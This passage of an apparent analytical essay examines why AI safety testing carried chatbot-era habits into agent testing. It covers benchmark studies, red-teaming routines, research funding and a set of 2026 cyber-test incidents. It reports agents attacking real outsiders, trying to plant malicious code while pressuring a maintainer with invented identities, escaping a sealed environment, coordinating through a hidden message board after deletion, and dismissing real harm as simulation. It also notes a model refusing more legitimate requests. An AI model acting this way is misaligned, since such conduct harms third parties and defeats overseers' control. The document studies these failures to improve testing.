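Sometimes a chat test makes an agent look more dangerous than it is. In *Mind the Gap* (a different paper from Cartagena and Teixeira's, first presented in 2025), Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues broke an agent's work into a graph of separate actions and attacked it at each one. When they tested the bare models, 39.5% of attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B and 50.0% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Inside the agent, direct attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over its actions, and 16.7% against Gemini. GPT-OSS-20B was therefore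 safer than Gemini in chat but more vulnerable as an agent, although the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

When the researchers moved prompts that had worked on the bare models into the agent unchanged, they worked only 57% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 28% on Gemini. But attacks rewritten to suit the agent's situation achieved some goals that attacks on the bare model had not, and attacks succeeded more often at steps where the agent was calling tools. A team that only replayed its old jailbreaks against a new agent could therefore overestimate the agent's safety.

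### Harm that nobody asked for

All these comparisons start with a harmful request. To predict what an agent might do without one, chatbot testers can only ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are poor evidence. In a questionnaire, the model might read that a company is about to replace it and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. An agent in that position would see an email announcing a new version, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out that a copy was possible, and nobody would ask it a question. They accept that whether questionnaire answers still predict how agents behave is an open empirical question.

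*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 types of risk. Nearly all did well on content safety, which includes hate speech, privacy and help with crime. They did markedly worse on risky autonomy, where some agents kept pursuing their goal and ignored human attempts to intervene.

Tong and colleagues think this is because researchers defined content risks first and scrutinized them most, so developers have addressed them in training data and filters. If so, anchoring has affected the models as well as the tests. A team that measured only content risks would be measuring the part of safety that the industry has worked on longest.

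But a lower average on one test doesn't show that scores on another fail to predict it, because the models that do best on one may still do best on the other. The benchmark offers some evidence of this, since the Claude models ranked near the top for basic, emerging and industry-specific risks.

### Do agent tests agree with one another?

A chat score can predict agent safety in general only if agent safety is roughly a single property. Li and colleagues tested whether it is by running 12 models on four agent benchmarks and using Kendall's *W* to measure how closely the rankings agreed.

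Suppose *m* tests each rank *n* models. Add up each model's ranks, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If there are no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

*W* is 1 if every test ranks the models in the same order, and 0 if all the models have the same rank total. Here is a made-up example with three tests and four models, where rank 1 is the safest.

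| Model | Refusing harmful tasks | Resisting injected instructions | Keeping rules under pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The average total is 7.5, so *S* is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5, and *W* is 60/540, or 0.11. The first two tests give nearly the same order, but the third almost reverses it. *W* can therefore be low even when two of the tests match quite well.

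The real rankings gave a *W* of 0.10, slightly below the 0.25 that four random rankings give on average. The *p*-value was 0.94, so unrelated rankings would produce a *W* at least that high 94% of the time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to hit a target. Yet it was the safest on AgentDojo, where the danger comes from injected instructions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack succeeded against them.

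AgentDojo's rankings agreed closely across its simulated workplaces (banking, Slack, travel and office work), so random error is probably not the main explanation. Models seem to have fairly stable weaknesses within one kind of risk.

The result is still easy to overinterpret. The four tests measure different risks, so there was little reason to expect them to agree. The sample is also small, and the saturated InjecAgent added little information because ten of the 11 models in the calculation tied on it. The main limitation is that none of the four is a chatbot test, so the check can't show whether chat scores predict any of them. A chat refusal score might predict AgentHarm quite well, since both involve a user who asks for harm. But no single chat ranking could match all four agent rankings when they disagree this much.

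### The case for transfer, and newer models

A chatbot and an agent often run on the same model, so some behavior should carry over from one to the other. Anthropic reports that after it trained a model on a small set of chat transcripts that advise users about ethical dilemmas, the model's rate of agentic misalignment (harmful choices made while acting as an agent in test scenarios) fell to zero. This is good evidence that chat training can change how agents behave, but it doesn't establish that chat safety scores measure how much that behavior has changed.

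Agents also refuse many harmful requests. In Li and colleagues' check, nine of the 11 models with AgentHarm results scored 0.16 or less on a harm scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o had scored 0.48 in 2024. The two studies may treat partly completed tasks differently, though, and developers have had time to train on similar examples. But TechInformed describes a May 2026 paper in which six of eight leading models almost never refused when working as hacking agents. GPT-5.2 was one of the two exceptions, though it had the worst record in Cartagena and Teixeira's test, which checked whether models refused a request but carried it out anyway.

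Companies have since worked on the gap between chat safety and agent safety. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests in chat about as well as its predecessor, but refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably when working as a coding agent. It also refused more legitimate requests in that role. Chat scores alone would have shown almost none of this change.

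In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models, first on their own and then inside five research agents, with 50 harmful chemistry requests. The agents give a model instructions, databases and scientific software. The researchers also tried an automated attack that rewords each request in response to the model's last answer.

| Model | Largest rise in harmful answers to plain requests, in any agent | Attack success, model alone | Attack success, inside the agents |
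|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70 points | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 points | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 18 points | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | none | 2% | 8–30% |

For plain requests, the safety gap between a model alone and the same model in an agent shrinks from model to model and disappears with GPT-6-Luna. Under attack, the gap is smaller for GPT-6-Luna than for GPT-5.5 but remains. The effect also depends on the agent. One of the five agents made GPT-5.2 harder to attack than the model alone, while the other four made it easier to attack, two of them by 20 percentage points.

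These figures are rough because each request counts for two percentage points, the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once, and a language model rather than a chemist judged whether the answers were harmful. Still, the differences between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna are large. GPT-6-Luna was safer inside all five agents, but the attack succeeded on 2% of requests against each model on its own, so a team that tested only the bare models would have seen no improvement.

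## Red-teaming routines and the cyber test incidents of 2026

A safety team that replaces its chatbot benchmarks with agent benchmarks still has to decide who attacks the model, what counts as a success, and what the model can reach during the test. Teams tend to settle these questions early and then reuse the answers. In the summer of 2026, several organizations that already tested agents found that their testing routines no longer kept the tests from affecting outsiders.

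### What the usual routine takes for granted

In a typical red-teaming exercise, a team lists the harms it worries about and recruits people to attack the model for a set period. The team scores the results and passes the successful attacks to developers, who train the model against them or add a filter. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 and the hackers at DEF CON a year later roughly followed this routine. It works well at large scale. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute's testing covered 22 models and 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts.

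Each step made sense for a chatbot, and each rests on an assumption.

| Step | With a chatbot | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| List the harms | Hate speech, weapons advice, private data | The harm is something the model writes |
| Recruit testers | Experts or paid workers pose as bad users | The danger comes from the person typing |
| Attack | The tester writes and the model answers | The model does nothing until someone prompts it |
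| Score | A judge reads the reply | The reply contains all the evidence |
| Fix | Developers train the model to refuse | A refusal ends the danger |

Agents can violate all five. The routine also has no step for keeping the test safe, because a chatbot test hardly needs one. A convincing invoice-fraud email written by a chatbot stays in a log file, but an agent given the same job and a real mailbox could commit the fraud during the test.

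### How the written playbooks changed

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, issued its first top ten for applications built on language models in August 2023. By the first week of February 2026 it also had a top ten for agentic applications, which the security digest Last Week in AI (2026) highlighted. The gap of about two and a half years exaggerates the delay, because the 2023 list already put prompt injection first and had an entry for giving a model too much power to act.

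By January 2025, Microsoft's red team no longer assumed that the user was malicious. In its lessons from testing 100 products, testers may imitate a scammer or an ordinary customer who runs into trouble by accident. Other standards still focused on chat. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, grades answers to single prompts in 12 categories of hazard. That format suits the chat systems it was designed for, but AILuminate came out months after the first agent benchmarks.

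*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of people adapting chat-testing methods for agents. It describes tests by a network of national AI institutes, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The network's previous exercise, which it reported in June 2025, tested models in conversation. The agent exercise followed in July 2025, about six months after OpenAI launched its browsing agent, though the paper dates from January 2026.

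The institutes found too few public agent tasks for their purposes, so they rewrote some chat questions, changing "How can I do this" to "do this for me", and staff wrote imitation tools to match. Only a small share of the tasks had this adapted format, which is the kind anchoring would produce. HarmBench, the only one of the eight sources built around chat requests, supplied four of the roughly 156 tasks in each language. Most of the rest came from agent benchmarks, and the Kenyan team wrote ten new ones.

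The bigger change was in what counted as safe. In some tasks the user asked for help with something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file or website contained hostile instructions. A third group had no attacker. In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contained a password. An agent could pass the first group only by refusing outright, but refusing the user's task counted as a failure in the other two, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything.

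The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. In the earlier exercise, the best results had reached about 99%, and even the weakest category, prompt injection, had a higher pass rate than the best results for agents.

The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed and each task ran only once per model and language. Also, when a user's request was innocent but vague or risky, an agent that couldn't use the tools failed the task even though it had harmed nobody. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. A team that used the pass rate to measure danger would therefore overestimate the danger.

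Scoring was also hard to carry over. The institutes had two language models judge the runs and compared the verdicts with human annotators'. The models and the annotators disagreed on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and the models were usually more lenient. In one run, a judge's output recorded that the agent had started on the harmful task, but then classified the run as an outright refusal. Seah and colleagues advise testers to examine everything the agent did as well as the outcome, and to write separate pass and fail rules for each kind of task.

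The UK led a second part of the exercise, on hacking. Three of the institutes ran two open-source models on 119 capture-the-flag challenges, with ten attempts at each. Analysts then read transcripts for nine kinds of behaviour, including repeating fruitless steps, giving up and calling tools incorrectly. None of the nine was an attempt to go beyond the bounds of the exercise. The list suited these models, which weren't very good at hacking. On the harder set of challenges, one of them used up its whole allowance of text in about 81% of its failed attempts, and doubling the allowance hardly helped. About a year later, the UK institute had to deal with agents that were much better at hacking.

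### The UK institute's July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested agents for years. Its May 2024 update (AISI, 2024) describes cyber tests in which models could use a command line, run Python and edit files. The best models solved more than half of a set of challenges meant for high-school students.

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. It ran seven models on them in 122 runs, each requiring an agent to solve a cybersecurity challenge. On the morning of 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

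AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs, and counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert.

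AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. It wanted them to be able to download tools and to work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

Other parts of the set-up depended on agents behaving well. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but set no rules for using the open internet. AISI explains that it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. It relied on general security monitoring, which caught the problem only afterwards.

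In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. That doesn't fully explain the incident, because in other runs agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

The threat model for the test was a human attacker who uses an agent as a tool. To find out how much such a person could achieve, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the developers' cyber filters switched off and gave the agent the freedom an attacker would give it. A persistent agent was useful because it showed the full extent of the danger. In separate work, AISI had tested three earlier Anthropic models in simulated scenarios for misalignment, including whether an agent might cause harm that its user hadn't asked for. AISI therefore had some tests for each concern, but it hadn't set up the cyber test to watch for harm the agent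 might cause on its own initiative, even though the test gave the agent the means to do so. There was a similar gap at the companies where neither the moderation team nor the autonomy team was responsible for everyday agent harms.

### How well anchoring explains the July incident

AISI's explanation is unusually close to the anchoring thesis that defaults outlast the reasons for them. The institute had a reason for its default, and it kept the default even as models improved and that reason weakened.

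The reason also weakened quickly. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, AISI had found that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. If a team reviews its internet policy once a year, the models it tests at the end of that year would be almost three times as capable as those it considered at the last review at the slower pace, and eight times as capable at the faster one. A yearly review could go from adequate to much too slow even if everyone at the institute stayed just as careful.

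AISI used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a lack of technology is a poor explanation for leaving the internet open in this kind of test. But those controls also count against a broad version of the thesis, in which the whole institute held an outdated view of agents. If it had, it would probably have left its other tests open too.

The main objection is that open access still had a purpose. A test without it might underestimate what a criminal could do, and a default that testers still have a reason for isn't just a leftover. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but adds that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says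 of this and other recent incidents, "You just don't test without monitoring." If that is right, AISI made a security mistake that would have been basic with any generation of agents.

I put less weight on the missing monitoring than I would if AISI had treated the agents as dangerous. It had apparently considered the risk and thought it small, which would also make special monitoring seem unnecessary. But AISI wrote its account afterwards, and an institute may find it easier to admit that it updated slowly than that it was careless. Records of what staff said when they set up the test would be better evidence, and might also show whether a short testing window had discouraged them from reviewing the defaults.

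AISI's cyber tests had used agents for at least two years, and no chatbot was involved here, so the outdated threat model was based on earlier agents, which were less capable and less likely to reach an outsider. The incident is good evidence that a testing default can outlast the conditions that justified it, but it provides no evidence that chatbot tests delayed the move to agent tests.

### Misconfigurations, an escape and a shared supplier

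AISI's incident was one of several that came to light within a few weeks. The headlines were similar, but the testers had made different mistakes.

| Who ran or commissioned the test | Internet access | Worst reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open on purpose | An attempt to plant malicious code, which a person refused |
| Anthropic, with the testing company Irregular | Open by mistake | Unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems and data |
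| OpenAI | Closed, but agents found a way out | A break-in at the AI company Hugging Face |
| Meta | Open by mistake | A model exploited a weakness at another company |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. All three took place in environments that Irregular had built. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

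The first search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these (Anthropic, 2026).

The open connection itself looks like an ordinary error. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew about it, so nobody had judged it acceptable, and people misconfigure networks whatever their view of AI. But the error mattered so much because there was little else to stop the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

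In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic's July post suggests this happened because a test containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk. That belief was reasonable while agents were too weak to do much damage if they got out. Anchoring therefore explains the missing second layer better than it explains the mistake in the first.

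In another test in Irregular's environment, the made-up target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked the site. Anthropic described the same kind of coincidence in the Opus 4.7 case. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs. When several companies use one supplier, a fault in its tools can affect all of them, even if their staff have different ideas about what agents might do. This is a simpler way for tooling to hold back safety than through habit, and it affects newcomers as much as established teams.

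The Hugging Face case fits anchoring less well. OpenAI had closed off the test environment, and its agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. They had also worked together. *Scientific American* reports that they used one of OpenAI's internal systems as a message board for weeks and set up another when the company deleted it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that alignment had failed as much as security.

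Two months would have been long enough for better monitoring to make a difference. But a behaviour can begin before anyone understands it, and the outside evidence covers only part of the period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July.

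### When an agent says it is only a test

Testers also had to revise their first explanation of the incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic called its three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as a sign that they believed it.

Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and varied the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did little to change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

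AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about the July incident after recreating the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

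The summer's incidents also matter for older test results. In the joint exercise, some agents carried out a harmful task while remarking that they were in a simulation, and the institutes attributed much of this to unrealistic tools. That was a sensible explanation at the time, but testers now have more reason to ask whether the same agents would have stopped in a real setting.

Monitoring software can make the same mistake as people. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. It did catch the other incidents. A separate monitor, which blocks actions while the agent is working, reliably caught such behaviour.

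Outside experts disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told *Scientific American*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Hobbhahn points out that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers with strong commercial reasons to prevent it, which suggests it is hard to remove.

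Anthropic's follow-up tests suggest that both the models and the test set-up contributed. In a simulated hacking task that couldn't be solved within the permitted bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time in this and related tests. The models faced the same tasks, so the set-up can't explain the difference between them. But when researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorized its attack, it went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm.

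Before the incidents, Anthropic had not run a cyber exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company says its pre-release testing did not reveal misalignment this severe. So the gap was in tests of how agents behave, an area where Anthropic had already done more than most.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. By 31 August it had resumed them under new rules. It also asked outside testers to accept these rules if they work with unreleased models that have reduced cyber safeguards. Tests now run without internet access by default, and testers must check this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, since agents tend to try other routes when the intended one is blocked. A live monitor is given the permitted scope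 and must end any run that goes beyond it.

One of the rules is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the first instruction still applies, but the second statement is false and gives the agent a reason to think that anything it reaches must be part of the simulation.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it has tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Open internet access, once standard in its cyber tests, now needs a specific justification. After these changes, AISI resumed most of its evaluations. It had also begun looking for similar behaviour in old tests, and had scanned about 40,000 past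 transcripts by the time of the first reports, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

These changes took Anthropic less than six weeks and AISI about nine. This suggests the old set-up had survived because nobody had made replacing it a priority, not because it was very difficult to replace. But an accident frees up staff and money that a warning might not, so the same work could have taken much longer in the spring.

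*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without AISI testing, for the first time. AISI had not yet resumed its highest-risk cyber tests. The pause may have been the reason, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

The new rules also make it harder to build realistic tests. Seah and colleagues want more realistic tools, partly so that agents are less likely to notice they are being tested, but a sealed network with no route to the internet is safer and less realistic. Anthropic is cautious about its own follow-up results because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. If testers follow that principle, they will need other ways to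 find out what an agent does when it believes the consequences are real, such as monitoring agents in ordinary use.

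## How funding categories steer safety research

Realistic agent tests take a lot of work, and researchers outside the AI companies often need a grant to build them. Grant programmes could keep the field focused on old threats through a feedback loop. A funder publishes a list of topics, and applicants adjust their projects to fit it. Reviewers then favour proposals in areas they know, because they can judge those best. The funded papers become part of the literature, which the funder consults when it writes the next list.

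Suppose a researcher wants to test whether AI agents split payments to get around a spending limit, but the closest topic on a funder's list is jailbreaks. The researcher has a better chance of getting funded if they present the project as a new kind of jailbreak. If many applicants do the same, the funder receives many good proposals about jailbreaks and none about payments, and may conclude that nobody is interested in payments.

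The largest funder in the field, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy when it issued most of the calls discussed here. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes how members of the funder's technical team write a section of a future call. They review the literature at length, which ties the call's list of topics to past work, but they also consult many outsiders, who can bring in new concerns. They also pitch neglected projects directly to researchers, and these projects don't need to fit the list.

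### An early bet on agents

In November 2023, eight months after the release of GPT-4, the funder invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, described such agents as "very new" and said their impact had been limited so far. The reason to test them anyway was that a capable agent could carry out an identity theft from start to finish.

Coefficient Giving offered $0.3 million to $3 million per project. It wanted tasks that resemble real work, at least some tasks with serious consequences, and scores that rise gradually as agents improve. To get these, it would accept tests that were expensive, hard to reproduce, graded by people, or limited to ten or twenty tasks. By the time the call closed in July 2024, Coefficient Giving had awarded $25 million. A companion call for research on the wider effects of language models led to only $2 million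 in grants, according to the funder.

The biggest grant in the table below went to Stanford University. It dates from July 2024, according to *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, a record from Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient's main donors.

| Recipient | Amount | What the agents are tested on | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
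| New York University | $2,077,350 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | Good Ventures |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |

The funder refused to pay for tests of a model's replies, even though most benchmarks at the time consisted of little else. This is good evidence against the prediction that new funding goes to established routines.

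But the call also excluded tests of agents' values and alignment, and any project that measured whether agents refuse harmful requests when someone uses a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Coefficient wanted to know how competent agents were when they didn't refuse. So the biggest early programme for agent tests had the same gap around prompt injection as the AI companies' published tests. The call's examples of eligible work included METR's tasks and the tests in Anthropic's first framework, so it largely continued the autonomy researchers' work.

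The exclusion probably did limited damage, since *AgentDojo* and *AgentHarm*, which test what the call ruled out, both appeared in 2024. Still, the $25 million on offer gave researchers who could have built either kind of test a financial reason to choose the kind the call funded.

### Two lists in 2025

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving issued two more relevant calls. In the one on capability evaluations, it again accepted only benchmarks for agents, because it thought agents posed most of the catastrophic risks it worried about. It was most interested in four abilities: doing AI research, adapting to unfamiliar opponents, undermining human oversight and hacking. Applicants could propose another ability if they had a specific threat model showing that a catastrophe would require it. A test of misdirected payments would have had trouble meeting that condition, even though the call was entirely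 about agents.

The call also encouraged applicants to build on Inspect, the UK institute's test software. That makes the resulting tests easier for others to run. It also gives researchers a reason to prefer tests that Inspect can already handle, though the funder also offered money to extend the software.

The other call was for technical safety research in general. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and took applications until 15 April 2025. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. These favourites illustrate the reviewers' step of the mechanism, because Open Philanthropy said they were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

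One of the funder's favourite topics was jailbreaks, which it defined as finding inputs that produce "competent, goal-directed behavior in LLM agents that the developers clearly tried to prevent". It especially wanted inputs that could come up by accident in ordinary use. An email that leads an agent to delete its company's backups fits this definition well, but a prompt that tricks a chatbot into giving a bomb recipe does not. Because the threat model had changed but the label had not, counting grants by label would overestimate how much money was going to chatbot tests.

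Familiarity may have mattered more at the other end of the list. The funder set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. New threat models often start as conceptual work. The funder's reason was that it is extremely hard to reason well about such risks, which is fair, but it also means that the least familiar ideas faced the toughest review. (It did expect to fund some projects outside all 21 areas.)

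None of the 21 short descriptions mentions prompt injection, although the definition of jailbreaks could include it. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had begun publishing results on it, so a funder could reasonably have left the topic to them. Later, in December 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for research that could make agents safer and more reliable.

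### How Cybench became a yardstick

The Stanford grant supported *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions. An agent gets a description and some files, then runs commands on a Linux system to look for a secret string, the flag. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 otherwise. A second scoring method splits each task into smaller questions so that weaker agents can earn partial credit. The researchers rated each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

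The researchers tested eight models on the benchmark's 40 tasks. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven without hints. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest people more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken them about 25 hours. The researchers intended the benchmark to stay relevant for years.

The paper came out in August 2024, one month after the grant's recorded date. Much of the work must already have been under way, so the call may have helped a project that would have existed in some form anyway.

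Other testers quickly adopted Cybench. By early 2025 the British and American government institutes had used it in pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In February 2025 Anthropic ran 34 of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 15 of them at least once. Anthropic said the result was not "load-bearing" for its threat model and that the tasks were mainly useful for comparing the model with others. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* also used Cybench to show the public how fast models were learning to hack.

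Scores then rose to the maximum.

| Model | Date | Tasks solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | August 2024 | 17.5% | 40 tasks, one attempt |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35.9% | 37 tasks, ten attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 76.5% | 37 tasks, ten attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | Average for a single attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | Average for a single attempt |

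The first row is from Zhang and colleagues, and the next two are from Anthropic. The last two are from *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The test conditions differ, and the first agents could take only 15 steps, so more generous testing may explain part of the early rise. Even so, a benchmark meant to last for years reached its ceiling in about 18 months.

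To some extent, the grant simply created the next fixed reference point. TakeOverBench, a website that charts models' scores on dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for choosing Cybench: its focus on security, its nearly 100 citations and its active leaderboard. The last two concern the benchmark's popularity. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was discontinuing a saturated set of its own AI research tests. But it still used Cybench for "general coverage" of hacking, and ran it again on Mythos Preview, which also got full marks. A company that retires any test loses the comparison with its own past results, and if the test is public, it also loses the comparison with competitors.

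There is little sign that Cybench misled anyone, though. Anthropic ran harder, custom-built network challenges alongside it. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic said in the card that it could no longer track progress with current hacking benchmarks.

The funder had looked for a replacement even sooner. About six months after the paper, it wrote that Cybench measured only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability. For example, Cybench didn't directly test whether a model could discover the most valuable unknown flaws. The funder asked for tasks that take world-class experts days or longer, though on the same page it recommended Cybench as an example of a challenging benchmark. Funded work shaped the next list, as the mechanism predicts, but mainly as something to improve on.

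The success of Cybench may say more about testers than about the funder. The 2023 call had made room for slow, messy, realistic tests. Yet the two examples that Coefficient gives of benchmarks from that call in government use are both tidy. Cybench checks for a string, and LAB-Bench is a multiple-choice biology test, which Anthropic ran without search or bioinformatics tools and already considered saturated in February 2025. So a call restricted to agents still helped pay for something close to an exam. (Coefficient says that testers have used other tasks privately, and those may be messier.)

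A captured flag also doesn't show how the agent got it. In one of Anthropic's own challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flag by searching the file system instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Cybench therefore can't show whether an agent would stay within its permitted limits, which was the problem in the UK institute's July 2026 incident. This gap follows from the 2023 call, which funded tests of agents' capabilities but not of their choices.

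### Do agent benchmarks speed up agents?

Some people in AI safety thought the funder should not have supported any agent benchmarks. A good benchmark can show investors what agents might be used for and show developers which changes make an agent better. If the world isn't ready for very capable AI, helping it arrive sooner does harm.

The funder largely accepted this argument. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023), Cotra, the programme's head, said that better measurements would probably bring superhuman AI sooner, but expected two benefits to outweigh that. If powerful AI was close, the results would convince more people of it, and governments and companies could tie precautions to measured abilities.

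Before launching the call, Cotra asked 47 senior people who worked on catastrophic AI risk whether it would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. But Cotra chose whom to ask, and people who work on AI risk may be more likely than others to believe that measuring it helps.

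The replies included specific doubts that the totals don't show. Nate Soares, who had no overall view, thought there was a good chance that such tests would create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when they showed danger. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said it depended on how much research into more capable agents the money would fund. For instance, he thought a $5 million training run to make a model better at games would be bad, but smaller experiments were probably fine.

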